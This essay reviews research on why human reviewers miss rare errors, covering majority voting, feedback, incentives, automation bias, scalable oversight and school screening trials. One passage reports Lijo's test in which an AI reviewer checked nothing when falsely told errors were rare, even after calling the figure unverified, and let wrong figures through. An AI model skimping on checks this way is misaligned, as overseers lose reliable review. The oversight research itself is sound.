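*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows that taking the majority view of several people can fail to correct individual misses when positives are rare. The paper uses data that Trueblood and colleagues published in 2021, in which undergraduates decided whether pictures of white blood cells showed cancerous "blast" cells. Experts had labelled the 300 pictures, half of which showed blasts. One experiment, with 39 students, used blocks with 25%, 50% and 75% blasts. Another, with 57 students, compared blocks at 50% with blocks at either 10% or 90%. The researchers told students the percentage before each block and gave them feedback during practice but not in the main task.

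As blasts became rarer, students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. According to one sentence in the paper's introduction, false alarms also rose, but the results clearly show that they fell. At 10% prevalence, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts.

To see what that does to a vote, suppose that each person has a chance p of recognising a given blast, and that people decide independently. A majority of three is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The crowd's chance of recognising the blast is therefore:

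p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A three-person majority's detection rate is higher than p when p is above one half and lower when p is below it. With 51.1% misses, p is 0.489, and the formula gives 0.117 + 0.367 = 0.484, so a majority vote of three people misses 51.6% of blasts. The same reasoning applies to seven votes.

| Misses by one person | Misses by a majority of three | Misses by a majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
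| 30% | 22% | 13% |
| 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% |

At a 51.1% miss rate, six more opinions do very little extra harm, but they also bring no improvement, which is the larger loss. At a 30% miss rate, they would have prevented more than half of the misses. The formula also assumes that all blasts are equally hard to recognise. In fact some are obvious and nearly everyone misses others, and a vote tends to classify each picture the way most people see it. Epping and colleagues drew real votes at random from the data and also found that the crowd's miss rate rose from one vote to seven in the blocks with 10% blasts. In the blocks with 90% blasts, the false alarm rate rose. In almost all other cases, larger crowds made fewer errors of both kinds.

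The students' strict criterion can make sense when only one picture in ten shows a blast, but it causes problems when their answers are combined by majority vote. Each student has already allowed for how rare blasts are, so the vote makes that allowance several times over. Seven people who each think "this looks a bit like a blast, but blasts are rare" will all answer no, even though their seven impressions together might be strong evidence of a blast.

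### Balanced feedback and recalibration

Epping and colleagues then tried two remedies in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Epping and a co-author, Duhaime, list an affiliation with Centaur Labs, which runs the platform, so they have an interest in showing that such labels can be good.

The experiment had 290 participants. A third of the pictures each person saw were gold-standard items, which had known answers and came with immediate feedback. The other two thirds represented the real work and came with no feedback. The researchers varied the share of blasts among the feedback items (20% or 50%) and the form of the answer (yes/no or a probability on a slider), which gave four groups. Blasts made up 20% of the real work in all four.

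When half the feedback items were blasts, people missed fewer blasts in the real work and raised more false alarms, whichever way they gave their answers. This made the two kinds of error much more even. Balanced feedback thus changed people's criterion for calling something a blast, even though the real work stayed the same.

The result may be partly due to the prize rules rather than psychology. Only feedback items counted towards the prizes, and contestants couldn't tell in advance which pictures those were. Half of the feedback items were blasts, so someone who wanted to win should have acted as though half of all the pictures were. The balanced feedback also raised the share of blasts among all the pictures a person saw from 20% to 30%. The experiment can't separate these influences. An organisation that only wants fewer misses may not care which influence reduced them, but it shouldn't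 expect the same result from reviewers who earn a flat wage.

The other remedy leaves people's behaviour alone and corrects the answers afterwards. If p is the stated probability that a picture shows a blast, the correction replaces it with f(p), where

ln(f(p) / (1 − f(p))) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The left side is the logarithm of the corrected odds. A positive β raises all the probabilities, and an α above 1 makes them more extreme. Epping and colleagues chose α and β to fit the gold-standard items, where they knew the truth. For example, the invented values α = 2 and β = 2.34 would change a crowd average of 35% to 75%, but one of 10% only to 11%.

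They applied the correction to individuals first and then to the averages of nine people. Among those whose feedback matched the 20% of the real work, the miss rates went like this:

- Individuals missed around 35 to 40% of blasts, whether they answered yes or no or gave probabilities. Crowds of nine missed 28% with yes-or-no answers, and far fewer than that with probabilities.
- Correcting each person's probabilities separately made things worse. Individual misses went up to 58%, and crowd misses hovered around 55%.
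- Correcting the crowd's average as well brought misses down to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

Correcting each person's estimates for accuracy increased misses because a single amateur's impression is weak evidence. When only 20% of pictures show blasts, a realistic probability will often stay below 50% even for a picture that does show one, so each yes-or-no decision becomes more cautious. The average of nine corrected estimates is also too low, because it doesn't reflect that nine people were independently suspicious. When that average was between roughly 29% and 43%, about three quarters of the pictures showed blasts.

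If α is positive, the correction never changes the order of the pictures, so correcting the crowd's average and then flagging everything above 50% is the same as using a lower cutoff on the uncorrected average. A team without statistical software could get much of the benefit by flagging an output when, for example, two of seven reviewers object instead of four, provided that it checks the rule against cases with known answers.

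The improvement carried over to image-recognition networks trained on the labels. Networks trained on the corrected crowd labels had the lowest miss rate of any trained on labels from the 20% feedback groups. Networks trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels themselves.

Blasts appeared in one of every five pictures, whereas AI failures are usually rarer. At that prevalence, 9% misses and 3% false alarms give a positive predictive value of 88%. At 1% prevalence, the same error rates would give 23%, and the error rates themselves might well get worse. The correction also depends on known cases that resemble the real work. If half the known cases are failures but only 1% of the real outputs are, a correction fitted to the known cases will overestimate how likely each output is to be a failure. Epping and colleagues therefore advise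 keeping two sets of known cases, one with a realistic share of positives for measuring performance and another with a chosen share for giving feedback.

Most other attempts to help people find rare targets have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also raised false alarms. Balanced feedback had a similar effect on DiagnosUs, and both results would be expected if the remedy mainly makes people more willing to say a target is present. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that newly trained airport security officers also miss rare targets, so training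 alone doesn't remove the problem.

### When people widen the category instead

In a 2018 paper in *Science*, Levari and colleagues found that people's criterion became more lenient as targets became rarer, whereas Wolfe's and Trueblood's participants had become stricter. People judged a long series of dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Similar things happened when people judged whether faces were threatening or whether research proposals were unethical. The researchers called this effect prevalence-induced concept change.

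Cox examines feedback as a possible reason for the difference, since Wolfe's participants learned whether their answers were right and Levari's never did. Feedback during the task can't fully explain it, because Fleck and Mitroff gave none and Trueblood's students got none after practice, and both groups still missed a larger share of targets as targets became rarer. But both groups had a clear standard to judge by. Fleck and Mitroff's participants already knew what a hammer is, and Trueblood's students had learned from corrected practice what counts as a blast. Levari's participants had no such standard for where purple ends and blue begins.

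The experiments also differed in the other items they showed. As blue dots became rarer, the dots shown were more purple overall, so someone who judges each dot against the recent ones will find an intermediate dot bluer than before. Seeing fruit and clothing doesn't make a vague shape look more like a hammer in the same way. People can also stop searching a crowded picture too early, while a single dot requires no search. This explanation for the differing results is a conjecture, and testing it would require varying these features separately in one experiment.

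If it is right, the same team of reviewers could err in both directions. When searching a long transcript for a command that deletes the wrong file, they would be more likely to miss it as such commands became rarer. But if they had to judge whether replies were condescending, with no examples and no feedback, they might gradually start counting milder replies as the worst ones disappeared. Their count would then stay level while the system improved. Mixing in a fixed set of old replies at intervals for the reviewers to judge again would reveal this drift.

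### How much effort to spend on a reliable system

People may also miss rare failures because looking for them is tiring and seldom turns anything up. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people searching for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. They state their conclusion in the paper's title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises an argument by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, about what it costs employers to keep reviewers attentive. When an AI system rarely fails, its reviewers spend their effort on outputs that are almost always right, and the pay needed to keep them checking properly rises sharply as the system improves. An employer may then rationally give up on oversight and accept occasional failures, delay adopting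 the system, or even choose a less reliable one because it keeps people engaged.

A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why rarer failures require larger bonuses. Suppose that checking an output takes effort that a worker values at $1, and that the employer finds out about a skipped check only if the output was a failure. If a share q of outputs are failures, a worker who skips a check loses the bonus with probability q, so the bonus must be at least $1 / q to make checking worthwhile. That is $10 when one output in ten is a failure and $1,000 when one in a thousand is.

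If the employer secretly makes one output in twenty a known failure, a bonus of $20 is enough no matter how reliable the system becomes. Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals use their method of inserting old cancers as a routine audit. Planted cases help an employer measure and reward vigilance, but they may not improve it much by themselves. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

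Bastani and Cachon's argument assumes that reviewers are rational and that attention takes effort, so how well it applies depends on how strongly reviewers respond to incentives. It also suggests that systems with predictable weaknesses are easier to oversee than systems with the same number of failures scattered at random, because reviewers can focus on the outputs that are likely to be wrong.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how long a reviewer should check a draft that contains at most one defect. The time needed to find the defect is random and averages κ minutes. The chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), so each further minute adds less to that chance than the one before. A defect takes R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and takes up c minutes later if the reviewer misses it. The best checking time is κ × ln(q / q†), where q is the share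 of defective drafts and q† = κ / (c − R) is the share below which checking takes more time than it saves. With Lijo's example values of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is about 0.85%, and the model implies the following.

| Drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Share of defects missed | Drafts that go out with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 3% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8% | 0.85% |
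| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 0.5% |

As the AI improves, the reviewer spends less time checking, and the finished work gets no better until checking stops altogether. The share of defects missed rises steeply, as it does in experiments on people, even though the model's reviewer never gets bored or misjudges anything. A rising miss rate can therefore result from allocating effort sensibly. The model leaves out false alarms, and the last column is exactly constant because of the assumed pattern of diminishing returns.

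Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer. An AI system drafted briefs with nine financial figures, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked them against company filings. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts. The reviewer could look up one line at a time, and under its instructions each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine lines therefore takes 27 minutes, which saves time on average if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts are defective.

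Lijo fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before the main run, but didn't register them with an outside body. As predicted, the reviewer checked more when told of a higher error rate. The increase wasn't gradual, though, which contradicted another hypothesis. In 96% of the 120 reviews in this test, the reviewer checked either nothing or everything. When told that 2% of drafts were defective, it checked nothing in three quarters of its reviews. At 5%, just above break-even, it checked every line in 54% of them, and at 10% or more it checked every line in all of them.

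Partial checking would have been slightly better at the lower error rates. When Lijo allowed only one lookup, the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors, because it often picked a suspicious line. At a 5% error rate, the expected time lost with one lookup is therefore 3 + 0.05 × 0.68 × 600, or about 23 minutes, compared with 27 for checking everything and 30 for checking nothing.

A falsely good track record led the reviewer to check less and miss errors. In 40 pairs of reviews of the same drafts, 30% of the drafts were defective. When told the true rate, the reviewer checked everything it needed to and let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups on average, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. According to the times given to the reviewer, the reduced checking saved 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of later trouble. Lijo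 ran 40 more reviews with an added instruction to treat claims about the track record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing.

The reviewer missed errors only when it hadn't looked up a line that exposed them. In all 20 cases where it looked up such a line, it corrected the wrong figure. Wolfe's observers had both a shorter search and a stricter criterion, but here the whole effect came from the search.

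The reviewer was one language model following costs written into its instructions, and Lijo points out that the results are not direct evidence about people. Lijo also did not test whether the reviewer gets worse as it meets fewer failures. The study varied the error rate the reviewer was told, and each session was separate, so there was no long run of sound drafts that might have made it less careful. The test with truthful rates had one defective draft at the 5% level and none at 2%. Finding even ten defective drafts at a 2% failure rate would take about 500 reviews, nearly as many as the 540 sessions in the whole study.

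## Experiments on how context changes a reviewer's judgement

Two reviewers can reach different verdicts on the same output even when failures are equally common for both. Their verdicts may depend on who supposedly produced the output, what they know about the subject, what kind of mistake the output contains, or how much work it takes to object. Each of these could change a reviewer's criterion for flagging an output or their ability to tell failures from sound outputs. An experiment can show which only if it includes sound outputs, because a stricter criterion reduces false alarms as well as hits.

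Much of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. But some deference is reasonable. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) applies signal detection theory to a person working alongside an automated detector. The best policy is to accept weaker evidence of a problem when the detector has raised an alarm and require stronger evidence when it hasn't. Likewise, a reviewer should require more evidence before overruling a system that is usually right, so it may be reasonable to miss a larger share of a more reliable system's errors.

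### Grades from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) largely avoided this ambiguity by giving reviewers enough information to work out the correct grade. Each of the 1,339 participants, all working teachers from across Greece, saw one student's exercise with five answers, a list of which were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10.

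The proposed grade of 5 was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. A computer randomly assigned each teacher to one of the two versions, and to a label attributing the grade to either a colleague or an AI grading system. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points from the fair grade. The table shows the teachers' average distance from it.

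| Proposed grade | Colleague label | AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected harsh grades less when they thought an AI had given them. The paper's headline figure, a 22% larger gap, is 0.30 divided by 1.38, where 0.30 is the difference after adjusting for teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. Before adjustment, the averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%.

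With lenient grades, the label made no detectable difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. An analysis combining both versions gives better evidence that it matters whether grades are harsh or lenient: the effect of the AI label was significantly larger for harsh grades. Under either label, teachers ended up further from the fair grade in the lenient version than in the harsh one.

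Monash Business School's own account, *AI blind spot*, describes teachers as less likely to correct the error, but the experiment mainly measured the size of the remaining error. The same average could result if a few more teachers left the 5 alone or if many teachers corrected it a little less.

Megalokonomou's explanation in the same article is that people read strictness as competence. The paper's statistical analysis attributes about 73% of the effect to how able teachers thought the grader was. But the paper also reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. This is hard to reconcile with the first result, because if teachers deferred more to graders they thought able, they should have corrected the AI *more*. Teachers also gave their ratings after entering their grades, so they may have adjusted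 their opinion of the grader to fit what they had just done.

The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the groups' intervals overlap.

The AI label seems unlikely to have made teachers worse at recognising a wrong grade, since they only had to count the correct answers. They probably wanted a stronger reason before overruling the AI. The experiment can't confirm this because it included no correct grades, which are needed to measure a false alarm rate. The teachers were judging work in their own field, but no real pupil's grade was at stake and each teacher judged only one exercise.

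### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

The Greek teachers could work out the fair grade from the list, but people who check an AI system's answers about surgery or law often can't work out the correct answer in a similar way. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways for a weaker judge, such as a person, to reliably check a more capable system. In an encouraging early result, Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone.

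Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-analysed those conversations and reached a less encouraging conclusion. On factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. People who sent no messages were the most accurate. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered when they already knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, rather than questioning it closely.

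This evidence is indirect, because people also tend to ask more about questions they find hard. But some questions were about long stories that nobody had time to read in full, so prior knowledge couldn't help. On those questions, the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy.

This strategy gives less protection as the model improves. Suppose a reviewer knows 30 of 100 answers and the model gets 60 right. If her knowledge is unrelated to where the model fails, she knows the answers to 12 of the 40 questions it gets wrong. She corrects those, which brings the joint score to 72. Now suppose a better model gets 90 right. It has probably learned the widely known facts first, so its remaining failures are mostly on questions she can't answer either. If she knows 1 of those 10 answers, the joint score is 91.

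The joint score has risen from 72 to 91 even though the share of failures she catches has fallen from 30% to 10%, so a higher joint score doesn't necessarily mean better oversight. In an extended version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) conclude that Bowman's results probably arose in part because people knew things the model didn't, and that this advantage shrinks as models become more capable.

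Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that lay people would find hard to answer alone. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with a language model. The model alone got 75% right, and people who talked with it freely got 69%, which was significantly lower. People who first read the model's arguments for both answers got 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model's score.

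How can people do worse than the adviser in front of them? *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of someone who forms an opinion and then sees an AI's answer. Write h for the person's accuracy alone and a for the AI's. Let g be the share of correct advice that people accept when their own first answer was wrong, and b the share of wrong advice that they accept when their first answer was right. The person's final accuracy is then:

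h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − b) + (1 − h) × a × g

The three terms cover the cases where both are right, where the person rightly rejects the advice, and where the person rightly accepts it. Someone who accepts everything (g = b = 1) is as accurate as the AI. With h = 50%, a = 75%, and invented acceptance rates of 70% for good advice and 60% for bad, a person scores about 69%. This person can tell good advice from bad to some extent, but loses more correct answers by rejecting good advice than they gain by rejecting bad advice.

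To match the AI's accuracy here, a person would need to reject bad advice at three times the rate they reject good advice. If the AI were right 95% of the time, they would need to reject it at 19 times the rate. So if success means overall accuracy, reviewers must get much better at telling right answers from wrong ones as the AI improves, just to do as well as accepting all its advice. An organisation that cares far more about a few dangerous errors may accept lower overall accuracy to catch them.

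According to the extended version, reading arguments for both sides improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but the protocol had no overall advantage. People may have become better at spotting errors, or just more willing to disagree with the model.

People had much more time in the main experiment. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received six questions, written by the model, to guide their research.

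People with guiding questions got 73% right and people without them got 74%. Both groups did slightly worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer from the model, even though each person had done about 16 hours of research.

The participants also stated how confident they were, which helps to separate criterion from ability. Their confidence in the model's answer rose after the research whether the answer was right or wrong, so they were moving towards acceptance. It rose less when the answer was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. The guiding questions seem to have weakened that ability slightly, because people who received them gained less confidence in right answers than people who didn't, but just as much in wrong ones. Experts who looked at the model's wrong answers judged that, on average, only 39% of the guiding questions were likely to lead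 a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants often explained that they trusted the model more because they had found nothing to contradict it. Some of this added trust may be justified. If research exposes 20% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one, then by Bayes' rule a search that finds nothing should raise confidence from 75% to about 79%. The added trust becomes a bias when people overestimate how likely their search was to expose an error.

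These results concern lay people facing questions chosen to be too hard for them, and Recchia and colleagues note that the bias may be weaker when experts judge. The researchers also tested only simple methods of oversight.

A warning may make people more alert to AI errors, but the evidence is limited. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people classified samples with the help of an AI that sometimes gave wrong advice. Afterwards, 93% of those who had received information about AI errors reported noticing some, compared with 82% of the others. The two groups' average estimates of the AI's error rate, 24% and 21%, weren't significantly different. People who reported noticing errors may still have missed most of them.

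### Which mistakes look worst

People may also see a failure clearly but not think it serious enough to report. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed participants series of ten images of people near railway tracks. A simulated AI had highlighted the people it supposedly detected, and the original images appeared alongside. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. Each of the three experiments had 33 lay participants and 48 series.

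In the first experiment, the average rating was 95 when the AI highlighted everyone, 66 when it missed somebody who was relatively hard to see, and 54 when it missed somebody in plain view. Even an understandable miss lowered the rating by 29 points, and an obvious one lowered it by only 12 more.

Participants' ratings depended more on danger than on visibility. When the AI missed a hard-to-see person, it received an average rating of 36 if the person was on the tracks and close to the train, and 82 if the person was far away and off the tracks. Although the instructions made clear that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it couldn't assess danger, participants seem to have judged it partly by how well it would prevent collisions.

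The average rating fell from 69 when a miss affected two of the ten images to 56 when it affected three, but missing the person in all ten didn't lower it further. Participants also rated a whole series lower than the average of their ratings for its individual images. For a miss in plain view, the series rating was 54 and the image average was 69. A team that asks reviewers to rate whole transcripts may therefore get harsher results than one that averages their ratings of single messages.

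The second experiment replaced the plain-view misses with false alarms, in which the AI highlighted an object such as a safety vest or a poster. The average ratings were 79 for false alarms and 65 for misses. However, almost none of the falsely highlighted objects were on the tracks, while many of the missed people were. When Müller compared only cases off the tracks, misses were rated lower than false alarms close to the train (69 and 78), but there was no significant difference at greater distances. Participants seem to have objected mainly to the AI missing people who might be hit.

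Seeing false alarms did not make people more forgiving of misses, a possibility Müller had also considered because an AI that highlights less makes fewer false alarms. Hard-to-see misses were rated 65 on average in the second experiment and 66 in the first. In the third experiment, the AI sometimes made both mistakes in the same series. Adding a false alarm to a miss lowered the rating by 6 points, whereas a false alarm alone had lowered it by 16 in the second experiment. People may therefore pay less attention to a second mistake when a worse one is already present.

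These ratings reflect how much people thought each mistake mattered, which is part of the cost of an error in signal detection theory. They don't measure sensitivity, because the mistakes were easy to see. If reviewers report only the mistakes that look serious, their reports will understate how often the system makes harmless ones. Danger was also partly confounded with visibility, because people who were hard to see were often far away, so a train might still have time to brake.

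### Extra work, bonuses and first impressions

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured both kinds of error and varied the working conditions. They asked 2,784 US crowdworkers to check ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves. Only the last seven figures counted towards the results, and four of them were wrong.

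Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They accepted more of the wrong figures than the others did and rejected fewer of the right ones, which is consistent with a stricter criterion for rejecting. There was no sign that the extra work made them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

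Beck and colleagues say the extra typing leads reviewers to take harmful shortcuts. Whether it does harm depends on how common failures are and how serious a miss is. Suppose the typing requirement raises the miss rate by five percentage points and lowers the false alarm rate by the same amount. In 10,000 outputs with 100 failures, reviewers would miss 5 more failures and raise 495 fewer false alarms.

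A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI. Those with less favourable views rejected more figures, including more correct ones, but they also caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues conclude that sceptics detect errors more reliably, but sceptics may not be better at telling right figures from wrong ones. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so rejecting everything would score 57% and accepting everything 43%, which gave an advantage to anyone inclined to reject. If only one figure in a hundred were wrong, the same inclination could lower accuracy. The researchers also did not assign people their attitudes, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

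For half of Beck's participants, the AI's first three figures were all right, and for the other half they were all wrong, but this made no meaningful difference to how people judged the later ones. Lijo's AI reviewer, by contrast, checked much less when told of a good track record. Being told an error rate may affect a reviewer more than seeing a few examples, particularly since Beck's participants could lose trust in the AI only if they noticed its early errors.

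The other change, a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants, didn't improve accuracy. The bonus was small and most people couldn't win it, so the result doesn't show that pay never matters. Participants may also have been trying hard already and found some figures too difficult to judge.

The type of error affected detection far more than the working conditions did. Participants caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for which emissions count, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. One figure was correct but looked wrong to people who didn't know two ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. There were just ten tables, so these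 percentages partly reflect which tables were chosen. Time doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since participants spent about 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not.

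## Field comparisons in schools, hospitals and online platforms

In most of the experiments on reviewers, the researchers knew how many errors there were to find. But a school doesn't know how many of its students are depressed, and a hospital doesn't know how many of its patients it has harmed. In field studies, researchers therefore send the flags from each method on to a more thorough check and count how many it confirms. The results depend heavily on what that check is and who receives it. Field studies can also measure whether anybody acts on a flag, which laboratory experiments leave out.

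### A randomised trial of depression screening

The best-designed comparison comes from *Screening in High Schools to Identify, Evaluate, and Lower Depression Among Adolescents* (Sekhar, Schaefer and colleagues, 2021), a trial in 14 public high schools in Pennsylvania. Within each school, either the 9th and 11th grades or the 10th and 12th were randomly assigned to screening, while the other two kept the usual referral system.

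Students in the screened grades filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire about symptoms of depression, in a median of 71 seconds. A score above 10 or any sign of suicidal thoughts counted as a flag. In the other grades, a flag meant a referral prompted by a student's behaviour. Staff could still refer students in the screened grades, so the trial compares screening plus referral with referral alone.

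The reference standard was a school team's judgement of whether each flag warranted follow-up. The team consisted of trained staff and people from local mental health agencies. It didn't diagnose depression, and it knew which group each student was in.

| | Screening plus referral | Referral alone |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 6,473 | 6,436 |
| Flagged | 1,026 (15.9%) | 200 (3.1%) |
| Confirmed by the team | 233 (3.6%) | 64 (1.0%) |
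| Started treatment | 80 (1.2%) | 35 (0.5%) |
| Confirmed, as a share of flags | 23% | 32% |

Screening led to more than three times as many confirmed cases, but its flags were less precise. The 23% slightly overstates the questionnaire's added precision, because it includes students whom staff would have referred anyway. The two groups are almost the same size, so subtracting one group's counts from the other's gives a rough estimate of what screening added: 826 flags and 169 confirmed cases. A school that adds screening to its existing referrals can expect to review about five extra flags for every extra case it confirms.

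Neither percentage is strictly a positive predictive value, because an unconfirmed flag wasn't necessarily wrong. In more than 80% of the unconfirmed cases, the school had recorded a direct referral to outside help or a meeting with staff, and then nothing further. Some of those students were probably depressed. An earlier study compared PHQ-9 scores with a proper diagnosis and found that a score above 10 had 89.5% sensitivity, 77.5% specificity and a positive predictive value of only 15.2%. By Bayes' rule, these figures imply that about 4% of the adolescents in that study had major depression. At 10% prevalence, the same questionnaire would have a positive predictive value of 31%.

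Departures from the trial's plan probably made the difference between screening and referral look smaller than it was. Schools didn't offer the questionnaire to 30% of the students who should have received it, mostly because of COVID-19 closures or absences. In the referral group, 440 students filled it in by mistake, and any positive questionnaire counted as a flag. If about a fifth of those students scored positive, roughly the rate in the screened grades, they would account for nearly 90 of the group's 200 flags.

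Screening changed both the number of flags and which students received them. It raised the odds of a flag about eightfold for girls and fourfold for boys. For white students, it multiplied the odds of a flag by 8.7 but the odds of a confirmed case by only 2.2, so the extra flags were much less likely to be confirmed. For Black students, it multiplied the odds of a flag by 2.6 and the odds of a confirmed case by 4.2, which suggests that their questionnaire flags were more likely to be confirmed than their staff referrals. This inference is tentative because the estimates for confirmed cases are imprecise (the interval for Black students runs from 2.0 to 8.7). But it fits the researchers' suggestion that screening may reduce racial bias in referrals, which had flagged Black students at a higher rate.

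Screening's advantage had shrunk by the last outcome, starting treatment. Among students with confirmed symptoms, 55% of the referral group and 34% of the screening group started treatment. Across both groups, the most common obstacle was that the school couldn't get a parent's permission. Sekhar and colleagues suggest that parents may be less willing to consent when their child is doing all right at school, and referral tends to miss such children. Another 61 students with confirmed symptoms were already in treatment, which the trial didn't count as a success.

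Screening creates work for school staff. One school withdrew after researchers screened 82 students in a single day, citing the demands on its staff. Participating schools had said that their teams could handle more referrals, so a school with a weaker team might find just as many students but help fewer of them.

A smaller trial in California middle schools, which Sekhar and colleagues discuss, found that screening had no effect on how many students started treatment. Its students were younger, and it counted the highest-scoring 20% in each school as positive, regardless of how many students were depressed.

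### Gifted children whom nobody referred

A natural experiment in a Florida school district has a stronger reference standard, although the aim there was to find talent rather than problems. *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students* (Card and Giuliano, 2016) examines what happened when the district stopped relying entirely on parents and teachers to nominate children for its gifted programme. From 2005, every second grader took a non-verbal reasoning test in class. A high score qualified a child for a full IQ test with a psychologist, and parents and teachers could still nominate others.

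This resembles the two-stage system that McBee (2016) describes, in which everyone takes a cheap test and those who pass take a more accurate one. Most children needed an IQ of at least 130 to qualify, but the threshold was 116 for children from low-income families and those still learning English. The district kept these thresholds when it introduced screening, so any increase came from testing different children.

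The share of third graders classified as gifted rose from 3.3% to 5.5%. After allowing for an existing trend, Card and Giuliano put the effect at about 1.5 percentage points, and a comparison with similar schools elsewhere in Florida gave nearly the same estimate. The district suspended the screening programme in 2010 to save money, and by 2011 the share had returned to its old level. This suggests that the increase depended on the screening itself, since some of it should have lasted if parents and teachers had learned what to look for.

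The extra IQ tests were also well targeted. Before screening, 16% of children had an IQ test on record and 3.8% scored above their threshold, or about 24% of those tested. With screening, 24% had a test and 7.1% scored above the threshold, so about 41% of the additional tests succeeded (3.3 points out of 8). This doesn't show that the screen was more precise than teachers, because schools also give IQ tests to diagnose learning disabilities, which lowers the success rate before screening. But the Pennsylvania result, in which wider coverage brought less precise flags, doesn't necessarily hold elsewhere. It depends on how good the screen is and how many obvious cases people have overlooked.

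Screening found many gifted children whom parents and teachers had overlooked. Among children subject to the lower threshold, the share classified as gifted tripled from 1.4% to 4.3%. Within that group, the newly found children had an average IQ of 124.5, almost the same as the 124.2 of those the old system had identified. A fifth of the newly found children scored 130 or more. But they had lower marks on the state's reading and maths tests, and their parents were much less likely to speak English. Parents and teachers seem to have been noticing school achievement, which often accompanies high ability but isn't the same thing.

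Some of the gain disappeared later in the process. After screening began, 7.1% of children had qualifying IQ scores but only 5.5% received gifted status, a larger gap than before. The final decision also drew on the opinions of parents and teachers and on a checklist of "gifted indicators". Card and Giuliano don't establish why the gap grew, but it may have grown because the final decision still relied on the kind of judgement that screening was meant to bypass at the first stage.

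### The teacher as an imperfect test

Teachers also decide whom to refer for special education, and researchers have long treated this decision as a kind of test. Gerber and Semmel's *Teacher as imperfect test* (1984) gave the idea its name. A teacher has a sensitivity and a specificity, just as a questionnaire does, but compares each child with the rest of the class instead of a fixed score. A pupil who reads 60 words a minute stands out in a class that averages 110 but not in one that averages 65.

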